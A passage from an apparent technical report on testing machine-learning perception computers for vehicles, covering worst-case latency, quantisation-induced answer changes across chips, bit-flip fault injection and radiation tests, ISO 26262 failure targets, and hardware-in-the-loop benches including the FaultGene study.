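The second method is to run the program many times on the real device, take the longest run time and add a margin. For example, if the longest run takes 75 ms, a 20% margin gives a bound of 90 ms. This works only if the tests came close to the worst combination of input, load and temperature. A 20% margin on times measured in a cool room would not have covered the slowdown of the hot Jetson.

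Probabilistic methods estimate how often the program will exceed a given time. Extreme-value theory does this by fitting a curve to the slowest measurements. A common form is

P(X > u + y) = p(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where X is the execution time, u a high threshold, p the share of images that exceed it and y the time beyond it. The scale σ and the shape ξ come from the measurements, and when ξ is 0 the formula becomes p·exp(−y/σ). Suppose 1% of images take more than 70 ms and σ is 4 ms. At 20 images a second, the formula gives these answers for a limit of 100 ms:

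- If ξ is 0, an image exceeds the limit about once every 2.5 hours.
- If ξ is 0.2, it happens about every 8 minutes.
- If ξ is −0.2, it never happens, because no image can take longer than 90 ms.

*Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) warns that choosing one family of curves in advance can give unsafe estimates. Extreme value theory also assumes that the measurements are roughly independent and come from the same conditions as operation. Throttling breaks both assumptions, since a hot chip stays slow for many images in a row. No curve can predict the effect of a background job that never ran during the test. *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (2025) follows other work in bounding the tail with an inequality instead of fitting its shape. This removes the assumption about shape, but the measurements still have to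 represent real use.

Static analysis usually can't give a useful bound on response time for a learned model on a GPU, so the worst-case estimate depends mostly on how severe the test conditions were.

### What aviation asks of multicore processors

Most modern processors have several cores that run programs at the same time and share memory. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) gives guidance on using them, and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) is a close US counterpart. AMC stands for "acceptable means of compliance", so a maker may use another method if the regulator approves it. The guidance covers the three most demanding of aviation's five assurance levels.

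Its central idea is the interference channel, which is any property of the processor, such as shared memory, through which one program may disturb another. For the two highest levels, makers have to identify these channels and verify that their countermeasures work and that the programs together never need more than the processor can supply. A maker may time a program on its own only after showing that it has controlled timing interference. Otherwise, it has to determine the WCET by analysis and confirm it by a test on the real processor with all the software running. Under that rule, the van's display programs would have had to run during the timing test or be left out of the final product.

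The guidance also requires applicants to list any feature that changes clock speeds to save energy, and notes that such features may be undesirable on cores that run safety-critical software. It makes an exception for graphics processors controlled by another core, but only if the two are linked by conventional data buses and share no memory. The GPU in a Jetson shares memory with the main processor, so the exception does not seem to cover it.

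### A combined stress test

Heat, load, low voltage and memory pressure make each other worse, so testing each one separately can miss a late response. Lu and colleagues found that each 1 °C rise in the temperature of a Jetson's main processor raised the GPU's temperature by 0.72 °C, even when the GPU was idle. Low voltage also adds heat. A unit that draws 60 W takes 4.4 A from a 13.5 V supply and 6.7 A from a 9 V supply. Heat in the wires and connectors grows with the square of the current, so the drop to 9 V more than doubles it.

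A test of the delivery van's unit from the second section could go as follows:

1. Time the unit at room temperature and normal voltage, first with the model alone and then with all its software.
2. Heat the chamber to the highest temperature at which the unit has to operate, and lower the supply to the minimum voltage it has to tolerate.
3. Play crowded scenes to the cameras while the unit records data, sends messages and downloads an update.
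4. Add programs that keep copying large blocks of memory. Lu and colleagues used four, each copying 256 MiB at a time.
5. Continue until the chip's temperature stops rising, and then for at least another hour.
6. Let the unit cool, return to normal voltage and repeat the first step.

Testers can measure end-to-end latency by switching a screen in front of the camera from an empty road to one with a pedestrian. A light sensor on the screen starts a timer, and a pressure sensor in the brakes stops it. Both sensors use the same clock, so clock misalignment can't distort the result. The unit should also log the time of every stage, its clock speeds and its temperatures, because the total latency alone doesn't show what caused a delay.

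The unit passes if every response meets the 0.5 s deadline, counting the wait for the next image. If it fails, testers can remove one stress at a time to find the cause. If the failure disappears when the copying programs stop, the likely cause is memory contention, which better cooling probably won't fix.

### Deadline monitors and watchdogs

No test covers every combination of conditions, so the device also needs to detect late results in use. A deadline monitor checks the age of each result before the device acts on it. In a car, for example, each image carries its capture time, and the brake controller rejects a plan based on an image that is too old. The receiving component should run the check, because a frozen program can't report that it is late.

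A watchdog is a timer that the software must reset regularly. If the software stops resetting it, the timer runs out and the watchdog restarts the computer or triggers a fallback. A common mistake is to have a separate small program reset the timer, because that program may keep running while the perception software is stuck. It is safer to reset the timer only after perception and planning have each produced a new result. The watchdog also needs its own clock and should not depend on the processor it supervises. FAA guidance similarly suggests a "safety net" that is independent of the multicore processor.

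The time limit has to suit the vehicle's speed. Huang and colleagues' controller stopped their van if no new plan arrived within 2.2 s. In the runs with that setting, the van drove at up to 1.5 m/s, so it could travel 3.3 m in that time. At 20 m/s it would travel 44 m, more than the car's whole stopping distance. Restarting a computer can take many seconds, so a fast vehicle needs something else that can brake meanwhile.

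A temperature monitor can act before the system misses a deadline. In simulations reported in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, the chip avoided throttling when software chose between larger and smaller models by chip temperature, but throttled in every hot run when software monitored only latency. When the deadline was 25% longer, however, the latency-only software delivered more accurate results on time.

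A simpler option for the car in the budget is to slow from 72 to 71 km/h, provided its software detects that the computer has become slower. The car can then still stop within 43.3 m at 550 ms.

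## Does the device compute the same answers as the model that was tested?

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on a workstation and then convert the model to run on the device's smaller computer. The conversion can change some of the model's answers. These changes are present from the first day and usually recur on the same inputs, so testers can find them by comparing the two versions' answers. A fault in the device's memory or processor can change other answers later. Because such a fault may happen only once in years, testers have to cause it deliberately.

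### How conversion changes the numbers

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and it multiplies them by activations, the intermediate results for each image. Training software usually stores both as 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). Many small computers use 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) instead to save memory and time. Replacing the precise numbers with coarser ones is called quantisation.

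Suppose a layer's activations lie between −8 and 8. Eight bits can represent 256 values, so evenly spaced values are 16/255, or about 0.063, apart. Rounding to the nearest value changes a number by up to half a step, about 0.031. One such error hardly matters, but a model rounds millions of numbers per image, and the errors can add up.

Engineers set the range by calibration, which means running sample images and recording the activations. If one odd image produces a value of 80 and they widen the range from ±8 to ±80, every step becomes ten times as coarse. If they keep ±8, the 80 becomes an 8. This choice can greatly affect accuracy. In *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026), two vendors' tools quantised the image-processing part of the same detector, DETR. One version lost 37% of its accuracy score and the other lost nothing measurable. Shin attributes the difference mainly to calibration, because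 the tool behind the less accurate version set each range by the largest value recorded, while the other used a moving average.

Other parts of the conversion also alter outputs:

- **Compilers** merge and reorder calculations. In FP32, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1.
- **Number formats** can change without the engineer noticing. NVIDIA's converter, TensorRT, by default allows a shorter format, TF32, in models that the engineer has left in FP32.
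- **Camera processing** on the device adjusts colour, noise and sharpness before the model receives the picture. Even resizing matters. Shin found that a different way of resizing and cropping changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the effect of quantisation in the same test.
- **Memory limits** can force the device to use smaller images. A pedestrian 43 m away who is 65 pixels tall in a picture 1,920 pixels wide is only 22 pixels tall after the device shrinks the picture to 640 pixels.

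Some conversions fail completely but produce no error message. When Shin sent a quantised model to a Qualcomm AI chip, it compiled and ran normally, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% because the chip's software had discarded the model's calibration. Quantising with Qualcomm's own tool brought accuracy back to 73.5%. A compiler from another vendor, DEEPX, rejected the same kind of file, which is much safer.

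### Equal accuracy, different answers

In an early study of this problem, *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) used five phones to photograph the same pictures on a screen in a darkened room, then ran one image classifier on all the photos. Accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14–17% of the pictures, the classifier was right on at least one phone's photo and wrong on another's.

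Most of the disagreement came from image processing. Converting the same raw photos with two different programs changed whether the answer was right for 14% of them, and saving them in different file formats did so for nearly 10%. When the researchers ran identical image files on another set of five phones, the figure was only 0.64%. They traced that to how the phones decoded JPEG files. It disappeared with a different format, so the processors themselves seemed to make no difference.

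An 8-bit model can give different answers on different chips. Shin ran one ResNet-50 image classifier on several chips, using the same file and the same calibration. In 32-bit floating point (FP32), every pair of chips that Shin compared gave the same answer on all 1,000 test images. With 8-bit integers (INT8), two chips agreed on all 1,000 images only if they ran the same low-level integer code. Other pairs agreed on 958 to 965. The chips multiply and add the 8-bit numbers exactly, but they then scale each total back to 8 bits, and different code rounds it differently. Shin tested only one unit of each chip.

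The converter matters too. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four common tools and compared every answer with the original's. None of the 34 strict FP32 conversions changed an answer. The 8-bit versions did, as these examples from 7,854 images show:

| Model | Converter | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
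|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 |
| EfficientNet B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

An accuracy check would catch the last row at once, but it would probably pass the first. The reason is in a formula that *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit language models, uses for the change in accuracy:

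change = (answers fixed − answers broken)/N

In the first row, the conversion corrected 102 wrong answers and made 114 right ones wrong, so accuracy fell by 12/7,854, or 0.15 percentage points. The conversion changed about 320 answers, and the other 104 or so went from one wrong answer to another.

Many of these changes are harmless. In one of Rane's examples, the label changed from golden retriever to cocker spaniel, but the original model had given the two breeds similar probabilities, 0.14 and 0.12. However, a similarly small shift can lower a pedestrian's confidence score from 0.51 to 0.49, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 then stops reporting the person. Rane tested classifiers rather than detectors and ran the phone software on a desktop processor, so the percentages will differ for a car or robot.

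Rebuilding a model can also change its answers. Two ResNet-50 builds from the same tool, each calibrated on a different set of 256 images, disagreed on 3.44% of the test images. Testers therefore need to test the exact file that will run on the device.

### Comparing the device with the reference

To find these differences, testers run the original model (the reference) and the device on the same inputs and compare the results one by one:

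1. Run the reference twice. If its own outputs differ, some of the later differences may come from the test set-up.
2. Give the device images that the reference computer has already resized and prepared. Run an FP32 version first, if the device supports it, and then the final build. Differences that appear only in the final build come mostly from quantisation.
3. Start again from raw camera data and let the device do its own image processing. Any new differences come from that processing.
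4. Match up the objects that the two versions report. Count those that appear, disappear or move, and record changes in confidence.
5. Feed both sets of objects to the planning software and count the changed actions.

The last step separates minor differences, such as a bounding box that moves by one pixel, from dangerous ones, such as a car that no longer brakes. A manufacturer might accept many minor differences but no case where the device misses a pedestrian that the tested model detected within the stopping distance.

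Random test images are an inefficient way to find changed answers because most of them are easy for the model. Rane instead used the 200 training images on which the original model's top two answers had the closest scores. The converted model's answer differed on at least one of these images in all 40 conversions of image models that changed at least 0.5% of answers on the full test set, whereas 200 random images caught 95% of those conversions. The selected images gave no false alarms on exact conversions. For a pedestrian detector, the equivalent would be images in which a pedestrian's confidence score is close to the detection threshold.

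Even if no answer changes on 7,854 images, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 0.04%, with 95% confidence. At 20 images a second, that would be about one changed answer every two minutes.

### Errors in memory and processors

The textbook chapter *Robust AI* sorts hardware faults into three types. Transient faults happen once and leave no damage. For example, a particle from a cosmic-ray shower can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1. Permanent faults stay, like a bit stuck at 1. Intermittent faults come and go, often because of a loose connection or an ageing part.

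An ageing chip can make calculation errors long before it stops working. Chin and colleagues describe how sustained voltage slowly reduces a processor's timing margin, the spare time between a signal's arrival and the next clock tick. Once the margin is nearly gone, the signal may arrive late only when the chip is hot or its voltage dips, and a test at room temperature would miss the fault.

An undetected error of this sort is called silent data corruption. *Robust AI* gives an example from Facebook, where a computer sometimes calculated the size of a valid file as zero. The software then failed to decompress the file, and records went missing from a database. The computer's other calculations were correct, which made the fault hard to find.

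### One flipped bit

The damage from a flipped bit depends on its position. An FP32 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and 23 for its fraction:

value = ± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

Flipping the lowest fraction bit of the number 0.5 changes it to about 0.50000006, which is unlikely to affect any driving decision. Flipping the highest exponent bit instead changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm the other values in the layer.

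The damage also depends on the stored value. In the number 4, the highest exponent bit is 1, so flipping it turns the number into almost exactly zero. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) measured this by flipping single bits in one layer of a small image classifier, 65,536 times for each of two exponent bits. When the same bit was flipped, accuracy fell steeply for some values and little or not at all for others.

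INT8 numbers have no exponent, so a bit flip can't produce a value that large, but it can still cause a wrong action. Suppose a pedestrian detector stores its weights on the −8 to 8 scale above, and one weight in the last layer is 3. A flip in its highest bit subtracts 128 steps of 0.063, which turns 3 into about −5. If the activation for that weight is 0.5, its contribution to the pedestrian's internal score falls from 1.5 to −2.5. The total score then falls from 2 to −2, which lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.12 by the formula given earlier. The detector reports no pedestrian, so the planner treats the lane as empty and the car continues at 20 m/s.

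If a bit flip hits an activation, the next image overwrites it. At 20 images a second, the error lasts 50 ms, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 1 m. But a flipped weight stays in memory and can affect every image until the software reloads the model.

Most bit flips do less harm. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, so an error disappears if the number stays negative. Rounding hides small errors, and the detector reports the same pedestrian whether the confidence is 0.88 or 0.86.

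### Fault injection and particle beams

Testers can flip bits in software, in a detailed simulation of the chip, or in a real chip with a particle beam. Flipping them in software is cheapest and can be done before the chip exists. A model with 5 million FP32 weights has 160 million weight bits, too many to test one by one, so testers flip a random sample. About 9,600 flips are enough to estimate, within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, what share of flips change the model's answer. Bires and colleagues chose the flips more carefully and needed up to 72 times fewer than an earlier sampling method. They studied only single-bit errors.

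A chip simulation can also test faults in the small registers that hold numbers during a calculation. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated an 8-bit AI accelerator and flipped a random bit at a random moment in each run. The most sensitive registers were the 32-bit ones that add up the products, because they can hold large numbers and keep them for longer. A flip there changed the final answer up to 25% of the time in a simple digit classifier. The worst figure was 2.5% for a convolutional network trained on the same digits and 30% for the same type of network classifying colour photos. The study doesn't give the total number of flips, so it's unclear how precise these figures are.

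In a beam test, engineers put the real chip in a stream of neutrons or protons much denser than natural radiation. They usually can't observe each strike, so they count runs with errors instead of individual faults. Agiakatsikas and colleagues (2023), in *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, exposed an AMD chip to neutrons equivalent to more than 1.3 million hours at sea level. They ran several programs on it, including ResNet-50 on an AI accelerator. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, summarise the results of the 5,985 ResNet-50 runs:

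| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 2,964 | 49.5% |
| Changed numbers, same final answer | 2,886 | 48.2% |
| Changed final answer | 46 | 0.8% |
| Crash | 89 | 1.5% |

Only about one corrupted output in 64 changed the final answer. The maker of an image classifier could reasonably ignore the rest, since they leave the chosen class unchanged, but if a robot arm uses the output numbers directly as joint angles, every corrupted number changes an angle.

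Memon and colleagues' own test shows how long a silent error can last. They ran a small classifier on ten images, none of which showed a bird, while a proton beam hit the board. In one block of 100 answers, the first 61 were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird". The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 ms, and neither the system log nor the memory and power checks showed a problem. A watchdog like the one in the previous section would have accepted the wrong answers because they were new and on time.

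The wrong answers lasted about 0.9 s, until a scheduled reload ended the block. In that time, a car at 20 m/s would have travelled 18 m. The next block did not finish, so nobody knows whether the reload had cleared the fault. The beam also interrupted the program seven times during the test, and these interruptions were much easier to detect than the wrong answers.

Beam tests can also find faults that an injection campaign doesn't simulate. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), accuracy dropped suddenly and sharply in two of six runs of about four hours each, possibly because of faults outside the memory that the simulations had covered. But beam time is expensive, and a beam test reveals little about where an error began. It is best to use both methods, finding the weak spots by injection and then checking the error rates in a beam.

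### Failure rates and the ISO 26262 targets

Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. They can estimate the rate from a beam test by dividing the number of failures by the number of particles per square centimetre. This gives the cross-section, which they multiply by the natural particle rate. For example, with a cross-section of 10⁻⁹ cm² and the usual sea-level figure of about 13 energetic neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the chip's failure rate is about 13 FIT. At airliner altitude, the neutron rate is roughly 300 times higher, so the same chip's failure rate would be about 3,900 FIT.

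ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding level. It gives three numerical targets for hardware, which are only recommendations at ASIL B:

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous random hardware failures | Below 100 FIT | Below 100 FIT | Below 10 FIT |
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
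| Latent fault metric | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that comes from faults that can't cause danger on their own, because they are either harmless or covered by a safety mechanism. The latent fault metric concerns faults that cause harm only if a second fault occurs, and sets a minimum for the share of them that doesn't stay hidden.

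A design can meet a percentage target and still exceed the FIT limit. Suppose a model's weights fill 200 megabits of memory and each megabit has a rate of 100 FIT. The memory's total rate is then 20,000 FIT, or one flip every 50,000 hours. If fault injection shows that 1% of the flips are dangerous, the single-point metric is 99%, which just meets the ASIL D target. But the dangerous failure rate is 200 FIT, twenty times the limit of 10 FIT. That limit also covers everything else that could violate the same safety goal, so the memory's share must be below 10 FIT.

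A rate of 10 FIT is one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have about four such failures a year in total.

These targets exclude mistakes that a model makes on healthy hardware. If a detector dangerously misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours because of an unusual coat, that rate is equivalent to 100,000 FIT, but the misses add nothing to the hardware figure. Answers changed by quantisation are not counted either. ISO 26262 treats design and software errors as systematic faults and controls them through the development process, without a target rate. A data sheet that describes a chip as suitable for ASIL D is therefore not evidence that the model running on it can recognise a pedestrian.

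### Protection and its cost

Makers can protect a device in several ways. The overheads below come from simple arithmetic, and the real effect on speed depends on the chip.

| Protection | What it can catch | What it can miss | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Corrects one flipped bit in a 64-bit word and detects two | Errors made during a calculation | 8 check bits per 64 bits, or 12.5% more memory |
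| Range check | Numbers far outside the range seen in testing | Wrong numbers inside the range | One or two comparisons for each value checked |
| Checksum for each layer | Errors in multiplication and addition | Errors in the layer's input | About 0.4% more multiplications for a layer with 256 outputs |
| Image with a known answer | Faults that last until the next check | Brief errors | 5% of the computing time, at one image in 20 |
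| Duplicated computation | Errors that affect only one copy | Faults that both copies share | Twice the hardware or computing time |

Error-correcting memory is usually the first choice for protecting weights because they spend most of their time in memory. The main memory on Memon and colleagues' board had no error correction, but a smaller memory inside the chip did. It repeatedly corrected an error at the same address without affecting the software.

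A range check would have caught the 1.7 × 10³⁸ above but missed the weight that changed from 3 to −5, because 3 and −5 are both normal for that layer. A layer checksum uses the fact that each output is a sum of weights times inputs. For each input, the software adds up in advance the original weights that connect it to all the outputs. Multiplying each total by its input and adding the results should give the sum of the outputs. If it doesn't, there was an error and the device can repeat the calculation.

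Memon and colleagues suggest the known-answer image as one remedy for errors like their repeated "bird" answers, but they did not test it. Running one such image every second would have limited the error to about a second, provided its correct answer wasn't "bird".

Duplication is the most thorough protection, but it takes the most time or hardware. Running the model twice on the same chip would add 60 ms of latency, and the budget in the previous section had only 40 ms to spare. It also wouldn't reveal a corrupted weight that both runs read from the same memory. A second chip, either identical to the first or different, avoids both problems. Identical chips should agree on every image when working correctly, but they share any design flaw. Different chips are less likely to share a flaw, but by Shin's figures, they could disagree on about 4% of images when nothing is wrong. At 20 images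 a second, flagging every disagreement could raise nearly one false alarm every second.

Shin tried to remove the disagreement by restricting the scaling factors to powers of two, which had worked for two programs on a single graphics processor. Between two different processors, it reduced agreement from 958 images in 1,000 to 919 or fewer. A more practical approach is to compare the objects the two chips report and allow small differences, such as half a metre in a pedestrian's position. The software can also wait for several disagreements in a row before it reacts. Both allowances reduce false alarms, but they also let real errors within these limits pass. The maker therefore has to base the limits on the stopping distance.

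## What does hardware-in-the-loop testing add to simulation?

In hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing, engineers connect the real computer or sensor to a simulated world that reacts to its outputs in real time. This captures the device's own delays and hardware faults, which an ordinary simulation leaves out because it runs the software on a workstation. A late image or a flipped bit is dangerous only if it changes what the car does, and most timing and bit-flip tests stop at the computer's output. HIL testing can follow the error further because the simulator includes a road, traffic and a car that slows down when the software brakes.

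### From model to whole vehicle

Developers usually replace simulated parts with real ones in stages:

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing; the driving logic is still a mathematical model | The computer, sensors, car and surroundings |
| Software in the loop | The driving software, on a workstation | The device's computer, sensors, car and surroundings |
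| Processor in the loop | The software, compiled for the device's processor and running on it | Everything outside the processor, often slower than real time |
| Hardware in the loop | The device's whole computer with its operating system and connectors, sometimes also a sensor or brake unit | The rest of the car and the surroundings |
| Vehicle in the loop | A whole car, on an empty track or on rollers | Other traffic, and often everything the sensors detect |

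Later stages expose mistakes that earlier ones can't. A wrong braking formula shows up in the first stage, but a command delay caused by the computer writing a log file may not show up until the fourth. Only a test with real brakes can show whether they build up pressure more slowly than their data sheet lists.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests, and found that the name of a test stage doesn't reliably show which parts are real. One study, for example, ran its hardware-in-the-loop simulation without real-time constraints. The review therefore classifies six parts of each test separately: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, positioning, the car's motion, and the computer with its software. Test reports would be much easier to interpret if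 they did the same.

### One cycle of a HIL test

Suppose a car's camera takes 20 images a second and the simulator updates the car's motion every millisecond. One cycle goes like this:

1. The simulator renders the scene from the camera's current position.
2. The bench sends the image to the device in the real camera's format, at the moment when the camera would have sent it.
3. The device runs its detector, tracker and planner, and sends a brake command over the vehicle's network.
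4. At every millisecond step, the simulator reads the latest command and calculates the car's new speed and position.
5. After 50 ms, the simulator renders the next image from the new position.

The device's output usually arrives several cycles late. In the latency budget given earlier, when the computer is cool, the brake command leaves it 260 ms after the exposure begins, and by then the camera would have started five more images.

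A software simulation can pause until the software produces its output, so an inference time of 150 ms doesn't affect the result. On a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) bench, the simulated car keeps moving, and at 20 m/s it covers 3 m in that time. The simulator also has to run in real time. If it needs 60 ms to render each image but has to deliver one every 50 ms, the device receives its images late, and the testers have to discard the run because the simulator caused the delay.

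### Where the signal enters

A bench can feed the device at three points, and the choice determines which faults the test can reveal.

| What the bench supplies | What it tests | What it bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| A list of objects, such as "pedestrian, 40 m ahead" | Planning, braking and network messages | The sensor and the learned detector, including its mistakes and inference time |
| Digital images, lidar points or radar data | The detector, its timing and everything after it | Lenses, antennas and detectors, with any dirt, heat damage or misalignment |
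| Light or radio waves, sent to the real sensor | The sensor and everything after it | The air between car and object, and usually the sensor's mounting on the car |

Object lists are useful for testing a planner, because testers can put a pedestrian exactly where they want one. But a planner that has only been given perfect positions may perform much worse with a real detector.

A bench that injects finished digital images tests the detector but not the camera. Possenti and colleagues divide a camera into its lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor, and the injected images bypass all five. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that the system works with a wet lens. Adding drops to the images by formula doesn't show whether spray from a lorry would form the same pattern on the actual lens cover, or whether the camera's own dirt check would detect it.

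Engineers can test the real camera by placing it in front of a screen. The screen can't reproduce low sun, because a bright screen emits roughly 1,000 candelas per square metre and the sun's disc emits more than a billion. To test a radar, they can use a target simulator, which receives the radar's waves and returns them after a delay. The simulator delays the waves by 267 nanoseconds to imitate a car 40 m away, because that is how long they take to travel the 80 m to the car and back. It also raises their frequency by about 10 kHz to imitate a closing speed of 20 m/s.

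Tests with a real sensor in the loop are rare in published research. Of the 179 studies in the review that tried to make tests more realistic, three used a real camera in the loop, one a real lidar and one a real radar.

### A pedestrian test from requirement to verdict

Suppose a carmaker sets a requirement for a car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road. If a pedestrian steps into the lane 50 m ahead and stays there, the car must stop at least 2 m short, even if camera images arrive up to 200 ms late. The bench injects digital images, delaying each one by a set time.

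If each image keeps its true capture time, the device can detect that an image is old and allow for it, but it can't tell this from the time stamp if the bench substitutes the time of arrival. Late images can occur on the road with either correct or incorrect time stamps, so the test should include both.

The car needs 33.3 m to brake at 6 m/s². With the 460 ms response of the cool computer, it travels another 9.2 m first, which leaves a margin of 7.5 m. Each 50 ms of delay should reduce that by 1 m. The testers run each delay 20 times and vary the moment when the pedestrian steps out, since a step just after an exposure costs up to 50 ms more. The recorded margins here are illustrative:

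| Added delay | Margin by calculation | Smallest margin in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 7.5 m | 6.5 m |
| 50 ms | 6.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 100 ms | 5.5 m | 4.4 m |
| 150 ms | 4.5 m | 3.4 m |
| 200 ms | 3.5 m | 0.8 m |

The car never hits the pedestrian, but it fails the requirement at 200 ms. Up to 150 ms, the results follow the calculation, apart from the wait for the next image. At 200 ms, the car loses a further 1.7 m, equivalent to 85 ms, or nearly two images. The device's log might show that the tracker rejected some images as too old and took longer to confirm the pedestrian. The stopping-distance formula could not have predicted that, and a software simulation might have missed it if the times on a workstation were shorter.

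The maker can now change the tracker's age limit and repeat the same 100 runs. If a delay leads to a collision, the testers should also record the impact speed, because hitting someone at 50 km/h is a much worse failure than hitting them at 5 km/h.

### FaultGene

Writing tests like this for many faults and traffic situations takes a lot of work. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a language model to write them. Its test bench comes from an earlier project, described in *ADDT* (Autonomous Driving Digital Twin; Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). A workstation runs the CARLA driving simulator and sends images over Ethernet to an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier or Orin, which runs the driving software. The Jetson receives three or six camera streams, depending on resolution, at ten images a second and returns control commands 100 times a second.

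The study tested two driving systems. One is modular, with a learned detector, a learned planner and a conventional controller. The other, PilotNet, is a single network that turns front-camera images into steering commands and can do little more than keep to a lane.

The bench can inject four kinds of fault. It delays images, and an image delayed longer than the detector tolerates counts as lost. It shifts the recorded position and angle of a camera to imitate misalignment. Two other tools flip bits in the registers of the Jetson's main processor and graphics processor. The tests bypass the cameras because the images are digital and arrive over a network cable.

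**How the tests are written.** A person supplies an ordinary driving scenario, written in the programming language Scenic, and specifies a fault's type, starting condition and severity. The language model, Qwen3-14B, rewrites the scenario to include the fault. During development, Yuan and Kurdahi ran each new test and compared its video with one from a test an engineer had prepared by hand. A second model scored features such as road type and cut-in manoeuvres in both videos. Qwen3-14B received feedback and tried again if the scores differed too much, if the program crashed or if the fault had no visible effect on safety. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 600 corrected examples, after which it wrote each test in one attempt.

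On 200 new combinations of scenario and fault, 96% of the programs for the modular system compiled, and 93% of those ran to the end. About 89% of the tests were therefore usable, compared with 55% when a language model generated them in one shot, without the refinement. For PilotNet, the usable share rose from 53% to 85%. A score for how well the tests preserved the intended situation also rose, from 0.45 to 0.89 for the modular system, but it is less convincing because it comes from the same video-scoring model that guided the corrections.

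**What the faults did.** Yuan and Kurdahi report how often the car completed its mission instead of counting safety violations. The table gives this share, in per cent, for the modular system when the bench dropped camera images:

| Manoeuvre | Tests | 1% lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | Hand-written | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| | Generated | 97.9 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 92.4 |
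| Sharp turn | Hand-written | 100.0 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| | Generated | 99.6 | 98.6 | 94.8 | 86.2 |
| Overtaking | Hand-written | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |
| | Generated | 94.8 | 85.3 | 71.7 | 62.3 |

Overtaking suffered most, probably because the car has to track several moving vehicles while changing lanes. A manufacturer that tested only car-following would have concluded that losing one image in ten hardly matters. The percentage also doesn't show how the losses were spread over time. Losing every tenth image and losing all images for six seconds of every minute are both 10% losses, but the second is far more dangerous at speed.

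The car's failure rates on the generated and hand-written tests were within 4 percentage points of each other in every case except the most dangerous one, overtaking with 10% of images lost. In that case, the car failed 45% of the hand-written tests and 38% of the generated ones. Yuan and Kurdahi aimed to reproduce the pattern of weaknesses rather than exact success rates, and the generator did fairly well by that standard.

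Bit flips did the most harm in the controller, less in the planner and least in the detector. This is plausible, since the controller's output goes straight to the steering and brakes, while later images can correct a brief detection error. But these flips were in registers, where values change constantly. Flips in the detector's stored weights would last longer and could do much more harm.

The study estimates that preparing a fault type takes 10 minutes instead of 12 hours, a 72-fold reduction. Each run still takes 12 minutes on the bench, because a HIL test can't run faster than real time. A campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 fault types therefore takes 203 hours instead of 440, a saving of about 54%. With 10,000 runs, the saving falls to about 11%. These estimates exclude the hand-written tests that the training required.

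FaultGene can vary the traffic around a known fault but can't discover a new kind, because people still choose the fault types. *FaultGene* doesn't explain how a Scenic program, which describes roads and vehicles, triggers a bit flip inside the Jetson. The only baseline for automatic test generation was the one-shot language model, so it isn't clear whether random variation or a search algorithm would have found as many failures. Yuan and Kurdahi left timing out of the training and measured it only afterwards. The hand-written tests used for comparison ran on the same simulator, so their agreement with the generated tests isn't evidence that a real car would fail in the same places.

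### Simulated results against real ones

That kind of evidence requires running the same scenario in simulation and in reality. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this with a small car on indoor tracks. They drove it around real obstacles and repeated the drives in three other ways. In software-in-the-loop tests, everything was simulated. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car drove but received simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the car used its real sensors, and the simulator added virtual objects to their data.

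One driving system steered from camera images, and the other located obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track:

| Course | System | Real | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
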